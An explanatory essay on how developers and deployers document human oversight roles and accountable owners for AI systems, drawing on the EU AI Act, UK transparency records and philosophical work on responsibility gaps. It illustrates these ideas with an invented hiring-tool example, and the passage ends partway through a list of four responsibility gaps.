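# Documenting human oversight and responsibility while an AI system is being developed

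## What developers are asked to write down, and why

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can intervene when it goes wrong. Responsibility means that a person or organisation must answer for the system's results. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers increasingly expect developers to document both before release. The documents vary a good deal, but they essentially state what the human is there to do and who answers for the outcome.

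Current rules and guidance cover both oversight and responsibility, though not always together. The EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires whoever builds a "high-risk" system to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a voluntary framework under which organisations document who does what in managing AI risks. The framework also calls for policies that "define and differentiate" roles in overseeing AI systems, in an item reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-3.2*.

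In the UK, public bodies record both responsibility and human oversight on one form, which they publish. The compulsory fields of the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) include the job title of a "senior responsible owner", the information the tool gives the decision-maker, the points at which a person reviews the result, and the training users need. Central government departments have had to use the standard since a phased start in March 2024. By May 2025, 59 records had been published, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

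In an invented example, Firm A builds a tool that ranks job applications. Employer B licenses the tool and has two of its recruitment staff review the ranking before any applicant hears back. Firm A is the developer, the organisation that designs and builds an AI system (the AI Act calls it the "provider"). Employer B is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The two reviewers are overseers, whose task is to monitor the system and intervene when it goes wrong. Their oversight role consists of that task and the information, authority, time and skills they have for it. The accountable owner is the named person or post that must answer for what the tool does to applicants and can order a change or a halt. Firm A and Employer B could each easily assume that the other has an accountable owner. The oversight record is a document, begun during design, that states the oversight roles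 and the accountable owner.

Hiring is a realistic choice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists it among the AI Act's high-risk uses, along with education, public administration, credit scoring and medicine.

### Why the questions belong to development

By the time Employer B's reviewers open the tool, Firm A has already made most of the choices that determine what they can notice and change. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post. Firm A's default cut-off sends the lowest-scoring 800 to a folder labelled "not recommended" and shows the reviewers the other 200. Firm A's designers assumed that reviewers would spend about three minutes on each application, so reading the 200 would take ten hours, or five hours for each reviewer. Reading all 1,000 would take fifty hours. If the tool wrongly puts an applicant among the 800, the reviewers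 will probably never see the application, however conscientious they are, because of a threshold and a staffing estimate that Firm A fixed months earlier.

The interface and logging work in much the same way. If the screen shows only a score, a reviewer cannot tell whether the tool marked someone down for lacking a required licence or for taking two years off to care for a parent. If the software does not log when reviewers depart from the ranking, neither firm can find out later whether they ever did. Employer B cannot fix either defect by writing a better job description for its reviewers, because the fixes have to be made in Firm A's code.

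Article 14 reflects this dependence. Its opening paragraph makes oversight a requirement of design, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The developer may build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out, but in both cases has to do so before release. The overseers must then be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

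- understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

Most of these abilities depend on something Firm A has to supply, such as an account of known weaknesses, an explanation of each score, or a working override.

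The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* recounts one operator's testimony that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so she failed to notice when an overdose was coming. Software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports also played a part. Still, an instruction to "monitor the machine" would have been of little use to an operator who could not tell a dangerous message from a trivial one.

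Guidance on the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) gives a more practical reason for starting early. It strongly recommends that teams begin the record during design and development so that they can obtain all the information it needs. The deployer usually writes the record, but its supplier may hold the facts. The guidance includes a specimen record for a fictional council whose software allocates about 3,000 secondary school places a year. Case officers see how each factor contributed to an allocation, and a map of applicants' homes lets them check whether the distances look right. They can override the software's recommendation. The map is there because somebody considered, at the design stage, what a checker would need to see. The specimen describes the checking itself as a "sense check", without indicating how long officers have for it or what share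 of wrong allocations it would catch.

### Where the demand came from

In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability can disappear when computers take over tasks from people who used to answer for them. She started from Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. Accountability, in her sense, exists when blameworthy people step forward and answer. She named four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the argument.

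"Many hands" is the difficulty of tracing a harm to anyone when many people contributed to it. Nissenbaum found this problem at several levels, from companies where no one person makes all the development decisions to programs that depend on other programs and on hardware. Cooper and colleagues add that developers now build on models others trained. Firm A, for example, may have started from a language model that a larger company released for general use. A skewed ranking could then come from that company's training data, Firm A's adjustments, Employer B's settings, or a combination that nobody tested.

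In discussing "bugs", Nissenbaum objected to the habit of treating errors in modelling, design and coding as "natural hazards of any substantial system" for which no one is at fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since even a good statistical model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical skin-cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate. Its makers can describe any misdiagnosis as part of the expected error. That defence leaves out the people who decided that 94 per cent was good enough for release, and an oversight record can name them.

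A recruiter who tells a rejected applicant that "the system ranked you low" is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays a causal part but has no intentions. Ownership without liability describes software companies that claim strong property rights in their products but use the licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues found that this pattern persists in companies that cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. They also describe a newer variant, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a manufacturer blames misuse for a failure that its own unclear interface or instructions made more likely. Their example is Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot feature. This variant matters for oversight because a written oversight role identifies a human user whom the manufacturer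 can blame.

Naming an accountable owner therefore helps more with some of these barriers than with others. It gives an injured person somewhere to start when many people were involved, and it makes it harder to blame the computer, but it does not change a licence agreement. It may not even produce accountability in the fuller sense that Cooper and colleagues take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. If Firm A names its head of product in a file that no applicant, regulator or customer can consult, nobody is in a position to demand an explanation from that person.

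Twenty years after Nissenbaum's paper, a group of mostly computer scientists turned the concern into instructions for developers. Their *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas et al., 2016) assumes that there is "always a human ultimately responsible" for decisions that an algorithm makes or informs. It offers no argument for this assumption, which some philosophers reject.

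The text developed over the second half of 2016. A version with seven principles appears in the report by Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues on *Data, Responsibly* (2016), a Schloss Dagstuhl computer science seminar that ran from 17 to 22 July. *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* (Diakopoulos and Friedler, 2016), published in *MIT Technology Review* on 17 November, lists five: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. The group had dropped privacy and human experimentation because it thought other documents covered them well.

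Under the responsibility principle, a developer gives outsiders a visible way to seek redress and makes someone inside the organisation responsible for fixing problems promptly. Diakopoulos and Friedler wrote that this person needs the authority to deal with harmful effects. A member of the technical team could do this if they have the power and resources to change the system and the public can find their contact details. Diakopoulos and Friedler added that this was "not a statement about legal responsibility".

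A developer uses the social impact statement to commit to the principles. On responsibility, the statement covers who is responsible if the product harms users, how people can report a problem and seek recourse, and who will have the power to decide on changes at the design stage, before launch and after launch. Developers are to reassess the statement at least at those three points and publish it when the system launches. They are also advised to have a plan for managing the risks that remain after active development ends.

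The division into stages matters because who can change a system, and how easily, depends on the stage. While Firm A is still designing its tool, an engineer can alter the cut-off in an afternoon. Just before launch, the same change may delay a sale, so it becomes a commercial decision. After launch, Employer B has arranged its recruitment around the tool, and Firm A's engineers may have moved to other products. A record written at the start that names only one person could be out of date by the time the first applicant complains.

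The statement covers the accountable owner much more fully than the overseer. None of its guiding questions covers what Employer B's reviewers should check or how long they have to do it. There is also little sign that the *Principles* are being used. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists no use cases for them, but this is only weak evidence of low uptake because users have to submit use cases themselves.

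### Preventing harm and assigning blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people ascribe responsibility both forwards, to settle what someone ought to do, and backwards, to settle who was at fault. An oversight record can serve either purpose. Article 14 is concerned with the first, since it states that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But lawyers and regulators will also read the record after something has gone wrong. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP points out that if the technology causes harm and someone questions compliance, it will matter how closely a person followed the oversight instructions.

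One sentence often serves both purposes. From "Employer B's head of recruitment can suspend the tool", reviewers learn whom to call when something goes wrong, and an investigator learns whom to interview afterwards. The two purposes can conflict when Firm A has something awkward to record. Suppose its trials showed that reviewers rarely notice a good candidate whom the tool has ranked too low. Recording this would help Employer B, which could have its reviewers read a random sample of the 800 hidden applications. It would also give a rejected applicant's lawyer proof that Firm A knew of the weakness. A safer sentence for Firm A is something like "reviewers must verify all rankings and remain responsible for every decision". That looks thorough and does Firm A no harm, but it doesn't help anyone catch errors, and it shifts blame towards the two reviewers, who have five hours each.

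Diakopoulos and Friedler tried to keep the purposes apart by leaving legal responsibility out of their principle. That disclaimer can shape how a developer writes the record, but it does not bind a court that later reads it. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountability, which means answering for a harm, from liability, which means compensating the victim, and they favour strict liability for a range of harms that many people contribute to. Under strict liability, those best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if nobody proves that they were at fault. If that rule applied to Firm A, shifting fault onto the reviewers would no longer save it money, and writing a frank note about the tool's weaknesses would be less risky. Someone would still have to decide who was best placed to prevent the harm, which is not obvious in the hiring case because Firm A sets the default cut-off and Employer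 B sets the reviewers' hours.

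## The oversight role and what a full description of it contains

Human oversight is a job that somebody has to assign. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. On this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A recruiter who happens to notice an odd ranking is not an overseer until Employer B gives her the task, trains her for it and tells her whom to contact.

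### Overseeing, using, auditing and governing

The same recruiter uses the tool when she picks interviewees from the top of the ranking. She oversees it when she checks whether the ranking has gone wrong and can act if it has. An auditor usually examines later whether the tool and its overseers did what they should have. Governing the tool means deciding whether Employer B should rank applicants by software at all, what rules should apply, and who should use, oversee and audit the tool.

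The line between oversight and auditing is thin. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) focuses on what people do while a system is in operation, and sets aside after-the-fact auditing and the developer's design choices. But it includes periodic log reviews that can change how the live system behaves afterwards. A weekly review that leads Employer B to lower the cut-off therefore counts as delayed oversight.

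Researchers also disagree about how much technical work belongs to the role. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions as duties separate from oversight, even when the overseer also performs them. Gaube and colleagues include a technician who watches for declining accuracy and retrains the model. Their wider definition suits an oversight record better, because some errors show up only across hundreds of applications and someone has to look for them.

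### In, on and over the loop

Organisations often describe an oversight role with only a label. A human "in the loop" makes or approves each decision, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. "Over the loop" is vaguer because some writers use it to mean "on the loop" and others use it for someone who sets the system's limits in advance.

Even the most familiar label, "in the loop", combines ideas from three fields, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) used "in the loop" and "on the loop" for stages of trust, and expected to move people from the first to the second as confidence in the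 system grew.

Baum and Laux replace the spatial picture with a causal one, based on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process produces no decision without that person. With a human on the loop, it produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent or change them. On an older scale of automation, the computer acts at level five only if a human approves, and at level six unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Although these levels are adjacent, a distracted human blocks the action at level five and lets it proceed at level six.

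Employer B's two reviewers act as both a gate and a switch. In the earlier example, they are a gate for the 200 applicants on their screens, because none of these applicants gets an interview until a reviewer chooses them. If rejections go out to the 800 applicants in the "not recommended" folder unless somebody opens it, the reviewers are only a switch for that group. Firm A could advertise "a human in the loop", but this would be true for only 200 of the 1,000 applicants.

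A mandatory approval step does not guarantee oversight, because the person in the loop may approve every file out of habit. For this reason, Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared person who can intervene when needed, which is how they read Article 14, may protect people better than mandatory approval. Timing also matters. An overseer who can act before a rejection goes out can correct the decision for that applicant, while one who reviews logs afterwards or sets limits in advance can only improve later decisions.

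### Two layers and a cycle

Gaube and colleagues describe the setting in two layers. The task layer is the work that the AI system does or helps with, and the oversight layer is the work of watching and correcting it. Each layer has its own task, technology, people and organisation.

The oversight layer usually needs at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm, for example when a reviewer restores a wrongly rejected applicant. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system, the task or the staffing. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

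Overseers in all three parts follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose a reviewer notices that the tool has given an experienced nurse a low score. She finds that it missed the nurse's licence, judges that a qualified person is about to lose an interview, and restores the application. She then tells an engineer at Firm A, who starts a slower cycle to find out whether the tool misses every licence in that format.

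The cycle can break at several points that a description like "Reviewers monitor the ranking" leaves out. Monitoring fails if the overseer does not have the relevant information, overlooks it or misreads it. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if the available action is too slow or its downsides are too great at that moment.

### The template, field by field

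Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a documentation template for developers, deployers, auditors and regulators. The table lists the template's fields, with possible entries for real-time oversight of Firm A's tool.

| Field | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task layer: task | Goals, risks, measurable outcomes | Shortlist applicants; may reject qualified people; time to hire |
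| Task layer: AI system | Components, functions, inputs and outputs, autonomy, known failures | Scores applications and hides those below the cut-off; tends to mark down career breaks |
| Task layer: people | Users' skills, discretion, responsibilities and intentions | Recruiters choose interviewees and may depart from the ranking |
| Task layer: organisation | Reporting lines, rules, procedures | Recruiters report to the head of recruitment, who sets deadlines |
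| Oversight layer: task | Purpose, goals, outcomes and risks of the oversight itself | Find qualified applicants ranked too low; reviewers may run out of time |
| Oversight layer: technology (optional) | Functions, failures, interfaces, signals | Alert when a low score conflicts with listed qualifications; cannot read scanned certificates |
| Oversight layer: personnel | Skills, authority, responsibilities, intentions | Two trained reviewers can restore applicants; only the head of recruitment can suspend the tool |
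| Oversight layer: organisation | Team structure, procedures, governance, reporting, coordination, constraints | Reviewers report repeated errors to Firm A; six hours a day each |
| Process: monitor | Signals, their interpretation, frequency | Alerts and a random sample of hidden applications, daily |
| Process: assess risk | Method of assessment | Does the applicant meet the advertised requirements? Has the error happened before? |
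| Process: decide | Rules or judgment; documentation of reasons | Restore anyone who meets the requirements; log agreement as well as disagreement |
| Process: intervene | Type and timing of action | Restore before rejections go out; request suspension after three similar errors in a day |

Whoever completes the template repeats the oversight and process fields for systemic and compliance oversight, where relevant, and may skip or change individual points. This makes the template usable in very different settings, but a developer can complete it and still leave out something essential. The template has no separate line for time per case, which would have to go under "constraints". It also has no line for the accountable owner, so a developer who wants one complete oversight record has to add it.

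### What the trial in four domains found

Sub-teams of the paper's own authors tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and reading head scans. They found that it prompted structured reflection and exposed dependencies they might otherwise have overlooked. These trials show that experts can complete the template and learn from it. The sub-teams did not compare it with another method or measure whether oversight improved afterwards.

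In the hiring case, a system scores recorded video interviews. One module transcribes what applicants say, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates their fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite, but can ignore the scores.

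The same manager is the real-time overseer and uses a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad audio. A technician handles systemic oversight, using a dashboard of performance and fairness measures. Compliance officers judge whether the problems others report amount to unfairness.

Documenting these roles and their decision thresholds revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two designated overseers, where each may leave a problem to the other. The completed form lists three kinds of overseer and doesn't say which two are at risk, but they are most likely the manager and the technician. Both could detect that the system is failing applicants with certain accents, the manager in individual cases and the technician in group averages. The manager can disregard a score, and the technician can stop the scoring module. All overseers intervene at their own discretion, and no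 numerical threshold requires them to act. The manager could disregard ten bad scores and assume that the technician had seen the trend, while the technician's averages stayed within bounds. A better entry might require the manager to report after three bad transcripts in a week and the technician to reply within a day.

A numerical threshold will not settle every case. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux described a recruitment tool whose developer considers it fair if the selection rate for the less-selected group is at least 80 per cent of the rate for the other group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool suggests inviting four men and three women. The rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the ratio is 75 per cent, which is below the threshold. A supervisor may still say that three and four are roughly the same. The record therefore also has to state who decides when overseers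 disagree about a breach.

The organisation also expects the hiring manager to finish the hiring task quickly, but careful oversight slows it down. When one person has to be both user and overseer, Baum and Laux suggest that the organisation add an independent overseer at another level, or that the designers have the software flag where the user's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

The roles of user and overseer overlap even more in the insulin case, where people with type 1 diabetes both use the delivery system and supervise it. The system may adjust their insulin while they sleep, so their oversight at night depends largely on an alarm that wakes them.

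### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A form can be completely filled in and still describe a role that nobody could perform. One way to check is to use the criteria of Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. In a good version of the reviewer's job, for example, the reviewer sees the reasons for each score, can restore an applicant before any rejection goes out, has enough time, and wants to find mistakes.

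Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the "restore" button still responds, but Employer B's email software sends rejections based on the original ranking. The reviewer finds the errors and records them correctly, but the applicants still lose their interviews. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options".

To have epistemic access, she needs to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. If Firm A gives her only a score instead of the reasons, she can still restore anyone but cannot tell whom to restore. She may also need to know what went into the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14's list of abilities covers interpreting the output but does not mention the input. She could not learn from an explanation such as "no licence found" that the licence was in a scanned attachment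 the tool could not read.

Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. After five hours of near-identical files, the reviewer may be unable to keep her attention on the next one, even though she still has the button and the information. Telling her to be more conscientious would not help much, because the job itself wears her out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind would wander.

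She no longer has fitting intentions if Employer B pays her a bonus for filling posts quickly, since each restored applicant takes up time. A conflict can also arise without money. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness, but who can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable.

The first three conditions, in their view, are also what make someone morally responsible. So a reviewer whose button does nothing is not morally responsible for the wrongful rejection, regardless of what is written in the oversight record. The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about their situation, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one, though this does not show that they actually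 knew less.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds for "sufficient" and "fitting", because the requirements for a factory robot differ from those for an admissions tool. The conditions are therefore useful for finding what a role lacks, but not for deciding how much is enough. They are also less independent support for the framework than they might seem, because Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers.

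### Seventy-two seconds per application

Suppose Employer B now receives 600 applications a day, and its two reviewers have six hours each to check them. That leaves 72 seconds per application, assuming no breaks or paperwork. If together the reviewers override the tool 20 times a day and spend five minutes writing up each override, the average falls to 62 seconds.

Firm A's designers assumed three minutes per application. At that speed the two reviewers can read 240 applications a day, or 40 per cent of them. Reading all 600 would take 30 hours and require five reviewers. If the oversight record includes the statement "a human reviews every application", Employer B has to either hire three more people or limit each review to 72 seconds. That may be long enough to confirm that a nurse has a licence, but it is probably too short to work out whether a career break explains a low score.

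If Employer B keeps two reviewers, the role description has to state which 240 applications they read. They could read the 120 closest to the cut-off, 60 that triggered an alert, and a random 60 from the remaining 420. If the tool has ranked 5 per cent of those 420 too low, or 21 people, the random sample will contain about three of them and the other 18 will go unread. Reviewers who see three such cases a day would soon notice a pattern, but that would not help the 18 applicants they missed.

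So the reviewers provide systemic rather than real-time oversight for most of the 420. The description must name someone who receives the sample results and can change the cut-off. It should also no longer include a promise of individual review for people who will not get it.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could help with the selection by setting aside applicants whom the AI system has clearly assessed fairly. This would give the reviewers more time for the rest, provided that the software is right. Employer B would still need the random sample to find out when the software is wrong.

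The description also needs a limit on the workload and a plan for when applications exceed it. In the air traffic control case, supervisors can split a busy sector of airspace so that each controller has fewer aircraft to watch. The hiring form lists large numbers of applicants and limited time as risks, but contains no comparable measure. Employer B could let its head of recruitment hold back rejections or bring in a third reviewer whenever more than 240 files need reading.

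### Designing the job itself

Even with a manageable workload, overseers may not do what the description intends. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux contrasted giving an overseer two sheets of instructions, which an organisation can tick off as done, with testing whether the person then works as intended. Testing is slower and more expensive, but he would want it before trusting a policy.

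Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops that give an idea of what such a test might find. They gave 12 people with grading experience, in four groups, 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two sets of 41 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, which they later judged inefficient. One knew that the task was oversight but said, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams".

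When they considered checking only some of the answers, they had different goals. Some wanted to find points that students had not earned, some wanted to find students whom the system had wrongly failed, and some preferred whatever was easiest or most fun to check. At Employer B, one reviewer might look for weak candidates near the top of the ranking while the other looked for strong candidates near the bottom. Both would be "verifying the ranking", but only the second would help people whom the tool had wrongly rejected. A role description therefore has to specify which errors matter most.

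The participants then designed paper prototypes of a better interface. Two groups left out the accept or reject decision for each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them. These changes were meant to stop overseers from slipping back into grading. In Baum and Laux's terms, removing the accept button turns a gate into a switch, so answers that nobody opens keep the marks the system gave them. This is reasonable only if the overseers choose well which answers to open.

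Faas and colleagues combined the results with a theory of work design to produce 12 considerations for oversight interfaces. They include varied cases, a clear understanding of the role, feedback on the effect of interventions, some control over how and when to work, contact with other overseers, and a manageable workload. The study was small, and nobody tested whether the prototypes helped people catch more errors.

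A later field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of these problems lie beyond the interface. It followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a learning assistant that 159 students used. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, a far smaller load than Employer B's. The tutors still found the work repetitive. They were unsure what counted as good behaviour by the assistant and did not know whether their feedback changed anything.

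In week nine the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors choose which conversations to review, share cases with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written so far. Tutors valued being able to choose conversations and contact colleagues, but they still doubted whether their work mattered. All but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before, though eight people are too few for statistical tests.

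Faas and colleagues concluded that an interface cannot make up for a missing connection between an overseer's intervention and its effect. Employer B's reviewers would be in a similar position if they restored 20 applicants a day and never heard whether any of them got the job or whether Firm A had corrected the fault. The role description can require both firms to tell the reviewers by a set date.

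## What it means to be ultimately responsible for an AI system's outcomes

Even good overseers miss things, and someone then has to answer for the result. Suppose neither reviewer opens the file of the nurse whose scanned licence Firm A's tool could not read, and a rejection goes out the next morning. If she asks who is responsible, Employer B could truthfully give her several names, because "responsible" has several meanings.

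### Five senses of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, cause, mental capacity and liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci revise his list for AI in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Five senses matter for an oversight record, and each can apply to a different party. This could happen if, for example, Firm A's product manager knew from trials that the tool missed scans and kept this out of the manual to avoid delaying a sale.

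- Causing the outcome: an engineer at Firm A wrote the code that skips scanned attachments, as her specification required.
- Holding the role: Employer B's head of recruitment has the job of running a sound selection process, whether or not he ever saw the nurse's file.
- Being blameworthy: the product manager knew of the defect and hid it.
- Being legally liable: Employer B, as a company, may owe the nurse compensation, depending on the law that applies.
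- Having to answer for it: Firm A's head of product is the accountable owner, so she must explain what happened and have it fixed, even if she joined the firm after the release.

Richard Nixon separated two of these senses when he said of the Watergate break-in, "I am responsible but not to blame." *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) points out that he went through the ritual of accountability while playing down what he had done. An oversight record that states only that the head of product "is responsible" would let her do the same, so it also needs to state what she must do.

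### Who answers, and to whom

A person who is responsible for an outcome must have someone to answer to. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), calls the party that must explain its conduct the actor and the party that can question and judge it the forum. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his model, which Cooper and colleagues adopted, also fits companies. In the nurse's case, the actor could be Firm A's head of product and the forum a regulator. The head of product would have to explain why the tool skipped scans and why nobody warned Employer B. The consequences might be a fine or an order to withdraw the tool.

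If the head of product only sends the nurse a letter, she has given an explanation, but the nurse cannot question her or impose consequences on her. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not follow in every case. Publishing information is not enough either, because there may be no particular forum that examines it. The UK's published transparency records, for example, provide information that a forum could use, but they do not establish a forum to examine it.

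What an actor has to explain depends on the forum, meaning the person or body they answer to. If an AI tool rejected an applicant, a court would ask whether the rejection broke the law, a professional body would ask whether the engineers met its standards, and an applicants' group would ask how many other people the tool had rejected. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes". An oversight record is therefore incomplete if it names an owner but no forum.

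Bovens's model works best where both sides already accept that the actor owes an explanation. Johnson objects that, on a strict reading, an actor who denied owing one would not be accountable, so nobody could ever defy accountability. She prefers to call accountability a social practice, which people can help establish by demanding explanations. In 2022 she judged that this practice was still "in the making" for algorithms. She also argued that an algorithm cannot be the accountable actor, since it cannot have obligations, answer questions or face consequences.

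### The many-hands argument

Now suppose nobody at Firm A knew about the scans. The engineer left them out because her specification was based on applicants typing in their qualifications. The testers used 500 typed applications and found no fault. Employer B later added an upload button to make applying easier. Firm A's support team noticed the button but assumed the tool could handle uploads. Each decision was reasonable given what that person knew, but together they prevented the nurse from getting an interview.

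This is the problem of many hands again, but tracing every contribution would not solve it here, because no contributor had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame for the whole outcome. The problem also occurs without AI. Bovens describes public bodies in which committee members leave before anyone can see that their rules have failed, so that the organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

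Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to respond. It can hold the whole organisation to account, which saves the nurse from searching for a culprit but does not settle who will fix the tool. It can judge each person on their own contribution, which is the fairest method, though here it might find only four small oversights. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which he thinks is rarely fair except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can start with the person at the top, who then calls subordinates to account.

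Naming an accountable owner places responsibility first on the person at the top, who then has to find out what went wrong inside the firm. But that person may take more blame than their own conduct deserves. This is easier to accept if they have to explain and repair the fault than if they face dismissal or prosecution.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Many hands divide control among people. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with learning machines, nobody may have enough control to be responsible. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. His argument can be set out in four steps:

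1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives, and so had control over what they did and what followed.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for its normal use and the manufacturer for its defects.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it.
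4. Therefore neither of them is justly responsible for what it does, and nor is anyone else.

In Matthias's example of the ordinary case, someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. He contrasts this with a lift system that learns to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but could not have foreseen this particular wait. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias also thought that society could not realistically give up such machines.

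#### How much foresight does responsibility need?

Firm A cannot predict which nurse its tool will misjudge. But if its tests show that the tool wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants, it can expect about 20 wrong rejections for every 1,000 qualified applicants. Similarly, people blame drunk drivers who could not have known whom they would hit. Matthias replies that a statistic cannot guarantee that a particular error won't happen, so it does not settle who is responsible for that error. He is right about the single error, but Firm A can still be responsible for deciding that the error rate is acceptable, as with the skin-cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate.

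The premise is also more convincing when applied to blame than to having to answer for an outcome. A head of product who joined Firm A after the release had no control over the nurse's rejection, but she can still investigate and explain it.

#### Does learning remove control?

Firm A might train its tool once and then freeze it. The tool's behaviour would still be hard to explain, but testers could run thousands of applications through it before release, including some with scans. Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after installation. Even with those, the developer usually decides what the system may do, when a person must approve its output and how to stop it.

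Matthias considers having a human expert check every output, but rejects this for a cancer-diagnosis system because the system is meant to serve places that have no expert. Employer B, by contrast, has two people who could read a nurse's licence, and it decided how many hours to pay them for.

#### The decision to release

A developer that cannot predict how its system will behave still chooses to release it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system if it did not properly advertise the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer alternative.

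In an example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, a car company's manager puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They think that others can legitimately blame the manager for that decision. They consider it more controversial to blame the engineers, who have less power over the decision. An oversight record should therefore state who approved the release and what they knew at the time.

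This objection narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If Firm A tested the tool carefully, warned Employer B about its limits and monitored the results, releasing it may have been reasonable. The nurse would still have lost her interview, and perhaps nobody would be to blame.

#### No one responsible, or too many?

*AI and Responsibility*, by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, argues that many people are responsible for the harm, rather than nobody, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them in practice. The engineer, the testers, the support team and Employer B would each share responsibility for the nurse's rejection. That may describe the case better, but she would not know whom to ask, so she still needs a named person to contact.

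### Four gaps, and whether to close them all

Matthias was concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is only one of four gaps, and that each has technical, organisational and other causes:

- A culpability gap means that nobody is legitimately to blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap means that people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis.
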